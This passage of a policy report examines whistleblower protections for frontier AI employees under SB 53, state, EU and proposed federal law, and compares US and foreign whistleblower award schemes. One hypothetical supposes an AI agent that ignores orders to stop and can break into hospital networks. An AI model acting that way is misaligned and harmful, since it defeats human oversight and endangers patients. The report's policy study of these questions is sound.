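Covered employees can report these dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The chapter doesn't protect people who go to the press, even in an emergency. It also doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list omits Cal OES, the office that receives companies' incident reports. An employee can still report lawbreaking to Cal OES under the general law, so she may have to decide whether something is illegal before she knows where to report it.

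Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and response. It must also tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter, so the directors should hear about a complaint even if a manager suppresses it.

The channel has weaknesses, though. An employee can use it if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause", which is harder to show. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim if the company works out who she is and fires her. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop the company from trying to identify her, which may be easy if only a dozen people knew about the problem. The law also doesn't define the "reasonable"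 process it requires. Staff may not trust a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

SB 53 addresses contracts like OpenAI's by barring frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. If a company retaliates, the employee can sue under the same contributing-factor test that applies in nuclear power and aviation, and can ask the court to order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. If the employee wins, the court can also order the company to pay her legal fees.

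The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a much bigger threat to the company, but she has to be willing to sue.

### Four people and one launch

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco tests an AI agent before release and finds that it sometimes ignores orders to stop and can break into hospital networks. Management decides to release it anyway. Four people want to tell the Attorney General: a safety evaluator on the staff, an engineer who builds the company's billing software, a contractor who helped test the agent, and a researcher who left the company last month.

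An employee's protection depends partly on whether the launch they report breaks the developer's published safety framework. If it does, the developer has violated SB 53, but if the framework doesn't address the problem, the launch may be legal.

| Who reports | The launch breaks the framework | The launch breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it creates a catastrophic risk |
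| Billing engineer | Yes | Probably not |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | No, unless a court treats him as an employee who does safety work |
| Former researcher | Doubtful | Doubtful |

If the launch is legal, the billing engineer can't safely warn the Attorney General. She may not be safe telling the evaluator either, because the chapter protects reports by covered employees, and she isn't one. Once told, the evaluator could make the same report with full protection.

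The contractor's best argument is that he is really an employee, because he works full time for one company on a long contract. LawAI thinks a court might accept this. That argument would not help someone who works for an outside testing organisation, whom the developer can punish by ending the organisation's access to the model. Leaving out contractors and outside testers is a large omission, because AI companies rely on them for some of their most important safety work.

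If the researcher had reported the danger while she worked at the company and been fired for it, she could sue. But she left first, so the company can't dismiss or demote her. It could still threaten to sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement or try to cancel her equity, as OpenAI's contracts would have allowed. The chapter refers to employees but doesn't mention former employees, a gap that Governor Newsom's November recommendations would close.

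### Is the protection an illusion?

Some critics think the state legislature ruined the chapter with late amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the changes narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who has heard that California protects AI whistleblowers may speak up, lose her job and only then learn that she wasn't a covered employee.

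LawAI's verdict is more mixed, calling the whistleblower provisions a "partial success" whose main achievement is to increase the number of safety problems that employees can report. This seems closer to the truth. An ordinary employee who knows that her company has broken SB 53 has a legal claim that she didn't have in 2025, so "illusion" is too harsh a word for her protection, though it is fair for what contractors and outside testers get.

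LawAI also worries that an evaluator could report a danger with full protection and the Attorney General might still not act, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law. Bonta's public nuisance suit against OpenAI suggests that a determined attorney general can find a way to intervene, but a less determined one could take no action.

The chapter also applied to few companies at first. According to LawAI, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI was a large one, so it was the only company publicly known to be required to give its staff an anonymous reporting channel. The number of companies covered has presumably grown as companies have trained bigger models.

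### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter like California's, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader in several ways. Since 2022, it has covered former employees and many independent contractors as well as current staff. They can report anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. LawAI notes that significant harm to one person is enough, so the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people.

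In New York, therefore, all four people in the example would have a decent claim even if the launch broke no law. They would usually have to try in good faith to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. That could be risky for the contractor, because the company might decline to renew his contract, although he could then sue.

Illinois also has a general whistleblower law. Since January 2025, it has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public, as well as reports of lawbreaking. The employee needs a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause.

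California has more frontier AI staff than either of the other two states, but gives them weaker protection when they report dangers that break no law. The legislature could fix much of this without an AI-specific law, by extending its general whistleblower law to reports of dangers to public health and safety. That would protect the billing engineer and end the argument about who is a covered employee.

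### The EU's reporting tool

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it requires the employer to justify any punishment that follows a report.

The Directive covers breaches of law but not dangers that break no law, which looks like the gap that Bullock and Arnold describe. This gap matters less here because the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that released a model with safeguards its staff knew to be useless might well be in breach of the Act, and an employee who reported the danger would then also be reporting a breach.

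The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. Article 87 did not yet apply during the tool's first eight months or so. Anyone who used it to report a breach of the AI Act in that period was protected only if some other protection covered them, for example because the problem also involved product safety or personal data.

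The Code of Practice lists signs of a healthy safety culture, including telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

EU protection is less clear for an engineer in San Francisco. She can use the EU's reporting tool, since an American company that sells its model in Europe has to follow the AI Act. But if her employer fires her in California, a German or Irish court may have no power to give her job back, so the EU may receive reports from people it can't protect.

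### The federal bill

A federal law could cover staff in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, introduced the same bill in the House.

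One of the two things the bill would protect employees for reporting is an "AI security vulnerability", a security failure that could let a foreign country or someone else steal AI technology, such as a model's weights. SB 53 doesn't require a company to report stolen weights until someone gets hurt, but this bill would protect an employee who reported the vulnerability before any theft.

An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The definition has no minimum number of victims.

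Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, go through the rest of the bill:

- It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job.
- They can report to a supervisor, the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.
- A whistleblower who wins gets her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.
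- She has six years from the retaliation to complain, or three from discovering the facts if that is later, up to a limit of ten.
- Employers can't use a contract to make staff give up these rights, or force disputes about them into private arbitration.

This bill would protect the billing engineer, the contractor and the former researcher. They would have far longer to file a complaint than the 180 days that employees of listed companies get. But complaints would go first to the Labor Department, which has been losing whistleblower investigators and rarely rules for the employee, so the bill could protect people less in practice than its text suggests.

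Because it covers breaches of *federal* law, someone who reported only that her company had violated SB 53 would still have to rely on California's protection. That could change if Congress replaces the state rules. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported in June 2026 that Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft AI package would create whistleblower protections and override some state laws. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill, circulated in October, would override SB 53. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports of federal violations, so it would protect employees who reported breaches of the new federal duties. But if the override reached SB 53's whistleblower chapter, safety staff would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law, unless Congress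 replaced that protection.

### What the bill's supporters would change

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill but propose about a dozen amendments. The most persuasive one would protect people who work for outside testing organisations. A researcher who tests a model before its release might discover that the developer has published only the flattering results. Her employer has a contract with the developer but she doesn't, so on a plain reading the bill doesn't protect her from the developer. The amendment would cover anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress has already protected the staff of federal contractors in a similar way.

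The initiative also wants to delete the phrase about failing "to appropriately respond". It argues that whistleblowers would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This may overstate the problem, because the bill protects people who *reasonably believe* they are reporting a violation, so they wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. The phrase also sensibly gives the company a chance to fix the danger first. Still, no other federal whistleblower law uses it, and whistleblowers would have to guess how a court would interpret it.

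Another amendment would name equity explicitly. Courts haven't settled whether "back pay" covers only salary. Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures that the initiative cites. If a court decided that the term covers only salary, roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year might be excluded. The amendment would cost Congress nothing and would address the threat that Kokotajlo faced.

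An engineer whose visa depends on her employer can lose her right to live in the United States along with her job. Winning in court two years later won't help her much if she has already had to leave. The initiative would treat withdrawing a visa petition as retaliation and let her stay and work for up to two years at a time while her complaint is pending.

Several proposals would make retaliation riskier or harder to hide. Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise, as they already do under California's general law. The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which is $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. A rule modelled on the SEC's would bar employers from asking staff to sign a contract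 that might discourage a report. At present the bill would make such a contract unenforceable, but an employee who believes the contract is binding may still not report.

The large fines and prison terms may be hard to pass into law. Bullock and Arnold think the bill has a chance partly because it requires so little of companies, which only have to refrain from punishing employees who report problems. A $200 million fine would give companies a reason to lobby against the bill.

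### Trade secrets and security

The main objection to any of these laws is that whistleblowers may take valuable secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law drafted too broadly might let a disgruntled employee steal technical secrets and give them to a competitor without being punished. They think the bill avoids this by protecting only reports of specific and substantial dangers, made inside the company or to appropriate officials. Federal trade secrets law already protects people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to the government, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't help someone reporting a danger that breaks no law.

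The security objection is harder to answer, because a useful report about a dangerous model may have to describe how to make the model do something dangerous, and a report about weak security may explain how to steal the weights. The federal bill would let employees send these details to any of 535 members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they protect their email. LawAI found no requirement that the California Attorney General's channel be anonymous or confidential. Lawmakers could reduce the risk and make whistleblowers safer by giving them one well-protected place to send technical material, as the EU has done.

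The initiative proposes protecting employees who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. It admits that this would be unprecedented in the United States. The proposal excludes classified information, but a working method for getting past a model's safeguards usually isn't classified, so an employee who published one could still be protected. A narrower rule could protect employees who tell the public that a danger exists, but not those who publish the method.

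Some employees will go public whether or not they are protected. Lau and colleagues reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X in September 2026. The post accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". A general warning like his reveals no secrets, but it gives a regulator little to investigate.

### What happens to the bill in January

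The bill has had plenty of support and little visible opposition. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups urging Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, to back it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

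If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, Grassley and his colleagues would have to reintroduce it, and a committee would have to consider it from the beginning. Democrats will control that committee because they will hold a 56–44 majority in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues reported in December. The change of control needn't hurt the bill, since three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, but President Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Reintroducing the bill would be a convenient time to add protection for outside testers and for equity.

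## How do whistleblower award schemes work?

An award scheme pays a whistleblower a share of the money the government collects from the company she reported. She can qualify even if nobody has retaliated against her. An award can leave her much better off than she was before she spoke up, while the usual remedies for retaliation try to put her back where she was.

American award schemes work in two ways. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows about a fraud on the government can bring a "qui tam" suit, which means suing the company on the government's behalf and keeping part of the proceeds. Under an agency scheme, such as the SEC's, the whistleblower sends in a tip and the agency decides whether to bring a case. If the agency decides not to, the whistleblower can't pursue the case under the scheme, whereas a qui tam whistleblower can usually continue without the government.

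### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War, when contractors were charging the Union Army for shoddy supplies or supplies that never arrived. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority* describes how the law has changed since. Whistleblowers at first received half of what the government recovered, which led to abuse. In 1943, Congress cut both their powers and their guaranteed payments, and qui tam suits nearly disappeared. Congress revived the suits in 1986, after newspapers reported that defence contractors had charged $640 for a toilet seat. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, led that reform.

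The law covers people who knowingly make false claims for government money, and the lie must have mattered to the payment. Selling a dangerous product, even to the government, isn't enough by itself.

A whistleblower begins by filing her complaint under seal, which means the court keeps it secret and only the government receives a copy. The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join, as the appeals judge Don Willett explained in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026). Courts can extend this period, sometimes by years. The whistleblower may still be working at the company, which often doesn't know she has sued it. Her name normally becomes public when the court lifts the seal.

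If the government joins, it takes main responsibility for the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the case herself, but the government can join later and ask the court to end it.

The government can have a whistleblower's suit dismissed, as it did with Brook Jackson's. In September 2020, Jackson spent about two weeks working for Ventavia, a company that ran three of the sites testing Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and then told the FDA. Ventavia fired her the same day for not being a "good fit". She sued under the False Claims Act, arguing that the government had bought the vaccine based on fabricated data. The government first declined to join the suit, but later had it dismissed because it considered her claims meritless and contrary to public health policy, and expected that litigating them would burden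 its agencies.

On 13 November 2026, the appeals court upheld the dismissal. It also rejected Jackson's retaliation claim, because the False Claims Act protects efforts to stop *false claims*, and the trial judge had found that her complaint didn't show that she had tried to do so or that Ventavia knew she had. The case shows how awkward the law can be for someone whose main concern is safety. Jackson had to turn a complaint about how a clinical trial was run into one about how the government was billed.

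### What a qui tam whistleblower earns

A company that loses must pay three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower usually receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the government joined the case and 25–30% if it didn't. Her share is larger without the government because she and her lawyers have done the work and taken the risk.

Suppose a chain of clinics sends Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, 400 bills of $10,000 each for scans it never performed. The government has lost $4 million. A nurse sues and the clinics lose at trial. Triple damages come to $12 million, and the court adds a penalty of $15,000 for each bill, or $6 million. The clinics therefore owe $18 million. The nurse's award depends on who ran the case and how much the clinics actually pay.

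| Outcome | Clinics pay | Nurse's share | Nurse receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government joins and wins at trial | $18 million | 15–25% | $2.7–4.5 million |
| The nurse wins at trial alone | $18 million | 25–30% | $4.5–5.4 million |
| The government joins and settles for twice its loss | $8 million | 15–25% | $1.2–2 million |
| The government joins and wins, but the clinics go bankrupt | $3 million | 15–25% | $450,000–750,000 |

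A whistleblower's lawyers may take a third or more of her award, and if she loses she gets nothing. She also has to hurry, because the law generally bars her suit if a colleague files the same claim first. A court can cut her share if she planned the fraud, and she gets nothing if she is convicted of taking part in it.

### Is qui tam constitutional?

Some judges think Congress had no right to let private people sue on the government's behalf. Article II of the US Constitution gives executive power to the President and lets him appoint the officers who exercise it. These judges object that qui tam whistleblowers enforce federal law without having been appointed this way.

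In 2024, a federal trial judge in Florida accepted that argument and threw out a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who accused her employer of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The appeals court reversed the decision on 1 September 2026. Its opinion, *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (Branch, 2026), relied on Supreme Court precedents under which an officer must hold a continuing position. One concerned a surgeon whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined. He wasn't an officer because he might examine 50 applicants in a year or none. Similarly, a whistleblower takes part in one case, gets paid once if she wins, and leaves no vacancy.

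Every other federal appeals court to consider the question had reached the same result, according to *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (Chenery, 2026). But the Florida defendants had two more arguments, which the appeals court sent back to the trial judge. They argue that the President has too little control over these whistleblowers to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed, and that the whistleblowers use a power that belongs to him alone. Jackson's case weakens the first argument, since the government ended her suit over her objection after declining to join it.

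The question may still reach the Supreme Court. Three justices have expressed interest in it, and it takes four to accept a case, according to Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit's Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026). Two other appeals courts were also considering the issue in September. One of the cases concerns a $1.64 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, in a suit the government declined to join. At the hearing, two of the three judges asked why the challengers were attacking the whole law instead of its use in suits like that one, according to Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate*. If a court struck down only such suits, whistleblowers would still get their share when the government joins, but they could no longer proceed without the government.

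Agency schemes are much less exposed to this challenge because a government agency brings the case and the whistleblower only supplies information.

### Sending a tip to the SEC

Congress created the SEC's present scheme in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. A whistleblower receives 10–30% of what the government collects if she voluntarily gives the agency original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties and other sanctions.

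Information is voluntary only if the whistleblower provides it before the SEC asks her about the subject. It is original only if it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. A newspaper cutting doesn't qualify, but a careful study showing that a company's published accounts can't be true might. The information must also contribute to the case. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the agency turns down people whose tips its investigators never received or never used.

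The $1 million threshold applies to the sanctions ordered, but the award is calculated from the money collected. In September 2025, the SEC approved an award for a whistleblower who had identified witnesses and documents and helped investigators understand complicated transactions. By then the SEC had not collected any money from the defendants, so the whistleblower received no payment.

In smaller cases, whistleblowers now usually get the full 30%. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that they should if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and they did nothing that counts against them. The presumption therefore covers cases that bring in up to about $16.7 million, 30% of which is $5 million. In larger cases, the SEC weighs how important the information was, how much the whistleblower helped and whether investors were still losing money. It lowers the percentage for people who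 delayed reporting without good reason, as it did for eight awards in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

A whistleblower can send the SEC a tip anonymously if a lawyer submits it for her. She has to tell the agency who she is before it pays her, but it generally can't reveal her identity to the public or her employer. A qui tam whistleblower rarely gets this much privacy.

A whistleblower doesn't have to tell her company first, though the SEC may pay her more if she does. If she tells her company first, she has 120 days to report to the SEC and keep the earlier date. For example, if an accountant reports a fraud to her boss on 1 March and to the SEC by 29 June, the SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on 1 March, before that of a colleague who went straight to the SEC in April.

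These rules fit badly with the ruling against Paul Somers, which limited Dodd-Frank's stronger protection to people who have reported to the SEC. The accountant could earn a larger award by reporting to her boss in March, but she would be better protected if she also wrote to the SEC that day.

### Auditors and wrongdoers

Companies employ auditors and compliance staff to find misconduct, and if these people could collect awards for reporting it to the government, managers might withhold information from them. The SEC's rules therefore exclude most of them, along with directors and officers who learn of a problem because someone reported it to them. A compliance officer can still claim an award if 120 days have passed since she told the company's senior people, or if she reasonably believes that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial harm to investors.

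People who took part in the wrongdoing can sometimes get an award. This can be useful because participants in a fraud often know the most about it. Those convicted of a related crime get nothing, and others may receive a smaller percentage. The SEC also doesn't count sanctions against the whistleblower towards the $1 million threshold or the award, so whistleblowers can't profit from their own fines. In fiscal 2025, the agency reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

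### Paying for car-safety information

In 2015, after scandals over carmakers hiding deadly defects, Congress created a whistleblower award scheme for road safety, similar to the SEC's. Current and former employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can claim awards for reporting safety defects, vehicles that don't meet federal standards, and breaches of vehicle safety law, including its rules on what companies must tell NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. If the government collects more than $1 million, whistleblowers can receive 10–30% of it, according to Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024).

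Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, is the best-known person to have used the scheme. He went to NHTSA in 2016, according to Claims Journal (2021). Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) reported his lawyers' statement that he gave the agency evidence that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding a flaw that made engines seize and catch fire. Hyundai fired him that year, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. It reinstated him after South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission intervened, and he left soon afterwards.

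In November 2020, the two companies agreed to penalties totalling $210 million. NHTSA had concluded that they recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and gave it inaccurate information about the defects. But only part of the $210 million was cash:

- $81 million went to the government;
- $56 million was money the companies had to spend on improving safety;
- $73 million was deferred, and due only if they broke the agreement.

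NHTSA paid Kim $24.3 million, which was 30% of the $81 million and about 11.6% of the full penalties. If it had counted the full penalties, 30% would have been $63 million. The amount also shows that the first $1 million counts towards the award once a case passes the threshold, because 30% of the excess alone would have been $24 million.

A regulator that wants safer cars may reasonably prefer that a company spend $56 million on a testing laboratory rather than pay it as a fine. But every dollar shifted from the fine to the laboratory lowers the whistleblower's award. Kim had no say in how NHTSA divided the penalties.

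The award also depends on the company breaking the law. A carmaker must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. Suppose an engineer discovers that a steering joint can snap and tells NHTSA within a week, and the company recalls the cars as soon as the agency contacts it. She may have saved lives, but she gets no award because the company pays no penalty. If the company had hidden the defect for two years before she reported it, she could earn millions. The scheme pays for safety information mainly when a company has concealed it or acted too late, so in practice it helps to enforce the duty to report.

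### How the car scheme differs from the SEC's

The biggest difference is that the car-safety law generally requires internal reporting, while the SEC only encourages it. If a carmaker has an internal channel that protects staff from retaliation, an employee must use it before she can claim an award. She can skip it if she reasonably believes that she would suffer retaliation or that the company already knows about the problem. NHTSA can also excuse her for other good reasons.

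Compliance and audit staff have better prospects under the car scheme. LexBlog notes that NHTSA's rule doesn't exclude them, or directors and officers. This seems sensible for safety, because the person whose job is to track engine fires may be the only one who has seen all the reports. The rule does exclude people with relevant US criminal convictions, but someone who faces only a civil penalty can still claim.

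| | False Claims Act | SEC | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing covered | False claims for federal money | Breaches of securities law | Breaches of vehicle safety law |
| Who brings the case | The government or the whistleblower | SEC | NHTSA |
| Minimum size | None | Over $1 million in sanctions | Over $1 million in sanctions |
| Share of money collected | 15–25% if the government joins; 25–30% if not | 10–30% | 10–30% |
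| Is payment compulsory? | Yes, if the suit succeeds | Yes, if the conditions are met | No |
| Telling the company first | Not required | Not required, but may raise the award | Required, with exceptions |
| Compliance staff | Generally eligible | Mostly excluded | Eligible |

NHTSA proposed its rules in April 2023 and adopted them without significant changes in December 2024, nine years after Congress asked for them. The law let the agency pay awards in the meantime, as it did in Kim's case, but other engineers had to decide whether to risk their careers without knowing how it would judge their claims. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* lists only Kim's award, though the text seems older than the 2024 rule and the list may be out of date. One large award in a decade can attract publicity, but engineers can learn little from it about their own chances.

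### How many whistleblowers get paid

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, over 300 more than the previous record. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reported over $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from these and earlier qui tam suits. It presented both that sum and the $6.8 billion total, which includes the government's own cases, as results of a record year, but companies may never pay some of the money. According to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total counts court judgments that companies are still appealing, including the one against Janssen. Without Janssen's roughly $1.6 billion, the total would be about $5.2 billion, less than the $6.1 billion of 2014.

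The Janssen verdict appears to account for an even larger share, about 70%, of the $2.29 billion that came in fiscal 2025 from suits whistleblowers pursued alone. TAF Coalition, which represents whistleblowers and their lawyers, reports that total in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* and calls it impressive.

Most whistleblowers get nothing if the government doesn't join their case. According to Mondaq, the government joined about a quarter of qui tam cases between January 2009 and June 2020. Roughly 90% of those cases ended in a settlement, compared with about 10% of the others. The government presumably joins the strongest cases, so the gap doesn't prove that its help makes a settlement more likely. The settlement figures leave out the few whistleblowers who win at trial.

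The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and awarded a total of more than $60 million to 48 people. That is about one award for every 560 tips, or one for every 300 or so excluding the roughly 12,000 tips sent by two people. These ratios are only a rough guide to a tipster's chance of an award, because most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, and many tips, such as those about a stranger's suspicious email, were never likely to lead to a case.

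People who apply for an award succeed more often. About 15% of those who received a final decision that year got an award, and the SEC turned down the other 275. Many of those it turned down had presumably seen the agency announce a large penalty and hoped that an old tip of theirs had helped. The agency barred five people from the program for repeatedly making frivolous claims.

SEC awards have fallen sharply. The agency awarded $255 million in fiscal 2024, over four times as much as in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The firm also notes that the SEC had lost 17% of its staff and changed its enforcement priorities. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August, total payouts were slightly ahead of the previous year's, but the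 average award was the smallest in the program's history (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

A single large award can change a year's total, so the drop from one year to the next doesn't prove much by itself. Still, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people from 2012 to mid-2025, as Bullock and Arnold noted. That is about $5 million each, compared with an average of about $1.3 million in fiscal 2025. Because awards depend on penalties, a whistleblower's prospects can get worse when an agency brings fewer or smaller cases, even if the award rules stay the same.

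### The wait

Kim waited five years for his award, four for the penalties and one more for NHTSA's decision. Ronald Streck's case against the drug company Eli Lilly took 12 years. He sued in 2014, alleging that Lilly had underpaid rebates to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The government took until 2018 to decline the case. Streck won before a jury in 2022 and again on appeal in 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear Lilly's challenge in May 2026, according to his lawyers' press release, *WMHW Secures Victory; U.S. Supreme Court Denies Eli Lilly's Petition for Certiorari* (Walden Macht Haran & Williams, 2026). The judgment now exceeds $220 million. At the usual 25–30%, his share would be at least $55 million before legal fees.

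The SEC's annual report gives no average time from tip to payment, but the process has several slow stages. Investigators have to build a case, and the company may fight it in court. The SEC then announces that the case qualifies, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply. Staff make a preliminary decision, which an applicant can contest before the final one. A whistleblower who loses her job may wait years for an award, so she still needs protection against retaliation.

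### Awards outside the United States

Foreigners can claim American awards, as Kim did. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received more tips from Canada and the United Kingdom than from any other foreign countries, although both have begun to pay whistleblowers at home.

The Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates Canada's largest stock market, has run an award scheme since 2016. It pays 5–15% of sanctions in cases worth at least C$1 million, up to C$5 million. Unlike the SEC, it can pay up to C$1.5 million even if it hasn't collected the money, so the whistleblower doesn't bear all the risk that a fraudster has spent everything. It paid its first awards in 2019, a total of C$7.5 million to three people. Canada's tax agency has a separate scheme for information about offshore tax evasion, which pays 5–15% of the federal tax collected as a result.

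South Korea's scheme covers safety more directly. Under a 2011 law, insiders can report threats to public health, safety, the environment and consumers, as long as the company has broken one of several hundred listed statutes. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission can pay them a share of the fines and other money their reports bring in. For years it could pay at most 3 billion won (roughly $2 million), less than a tenth of what Kim got from NHTSA. But the commission can also give smaller rewards for reports that served the public without bringing in any money. The engineer who reported the steering joint in the first week could qualify for one of those.

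Britain was sceptical about awards for a long time, and its financial regulators advised against them in 2014. Its tax authority could pay informants, but it decided each amount itself and typically spent less than £1 million a year in total. In November 2025, the tax authority started a scheme modelled on those in the United States and Canada. If information leads it to collect at least £1.5 million in unpaid tax, the informant can receive 15–30% of that tax, excluding penalties and interest. The competition regulator also pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Britain has no comparable scheme for engineers who report unsafe cars.

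## Do awards bring better reports and less wrongdoing?

Awards for reporting fraud probably do bring better reports and less fraud. American researchers have found that larger awards lead to more lawsuits, apparently without making them weaker, and that a few big cases saved the government far more money than the settlements recovered. There is much less evidence on whether awards improve safety.

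### Why counting cases doesn't work

The number of frauds caught can stay the same even when awards greatly reduce fraud, because awards can also increase the share that is caught. Suppose companies in some country commit 1,000 frauds a year and the authorities catch 10% of them, or 100. If awards deter half of the frauds and double the chance of catching the rest, the authorities catch 20% of 500, which is still 100.

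A rise in cases is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that insiders are exposing frauds that would once have stayed hidden, or that there is more fraud. Reports can also increase for reasons unrelated to awards. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which doesn't pay whistleblowers, recorded 55% more whistleblowing cases in 2012 than in 2011, and another 42% more in 2013. The figures come from its 2014 note with the Prudential Regulation Authority, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, which argues against awards.

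Some researchers compare places or companies where the possible award went up with those where it didn't. Others look for signs of wrongdoing that appear even if nobody gets caught, such as a sudden rise in bills for one kind of surgery.

### Who exposes fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales worked out who exposed 216 frauds at American companies. Employees exposed the most, 17%, ahead of short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) with 14.5%, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). The SEC exposed about 7%.

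The three economists then compared health care with other industries. A health-care company that commits fraud is often overcharging Medicare or another government program, so an employee can bring a qui tam suit and earn an award. In other industries she usually can't. Employees exposed a larger share of the frauds in health care than elsewhere, as one would expect if awards encourage people to come forward.

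The comparison is clever, but at most a few dozen employees in the sample exposed a fraud. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to awards. For instance, a billing clerk may handle the false claims herself, while few people at a manufacturer see how the finance department values its inventory. The sample also includes only exposed frauds, so it can't show how much fraud stayed hidden in either group.

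### What happens when awards get bigger

The 94 federal trial courts in the United States belong to 12 regions, each with an appeals court whose rulings bind only the courts below it. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, took advantage of three rulings that each made qui tam suits more profitable in one region:

- In 1994, the appeals court for California and other western states stopped the Justice Department from blocking settlements in cases it hadn't joined. A whistleblower could now offer the company a wide release from liability in return for a bigger payment.
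- In 2002, another appeals court allowed damages higher than the whistleblower had claimed in her original complaint.
- In 2007, a third allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses.

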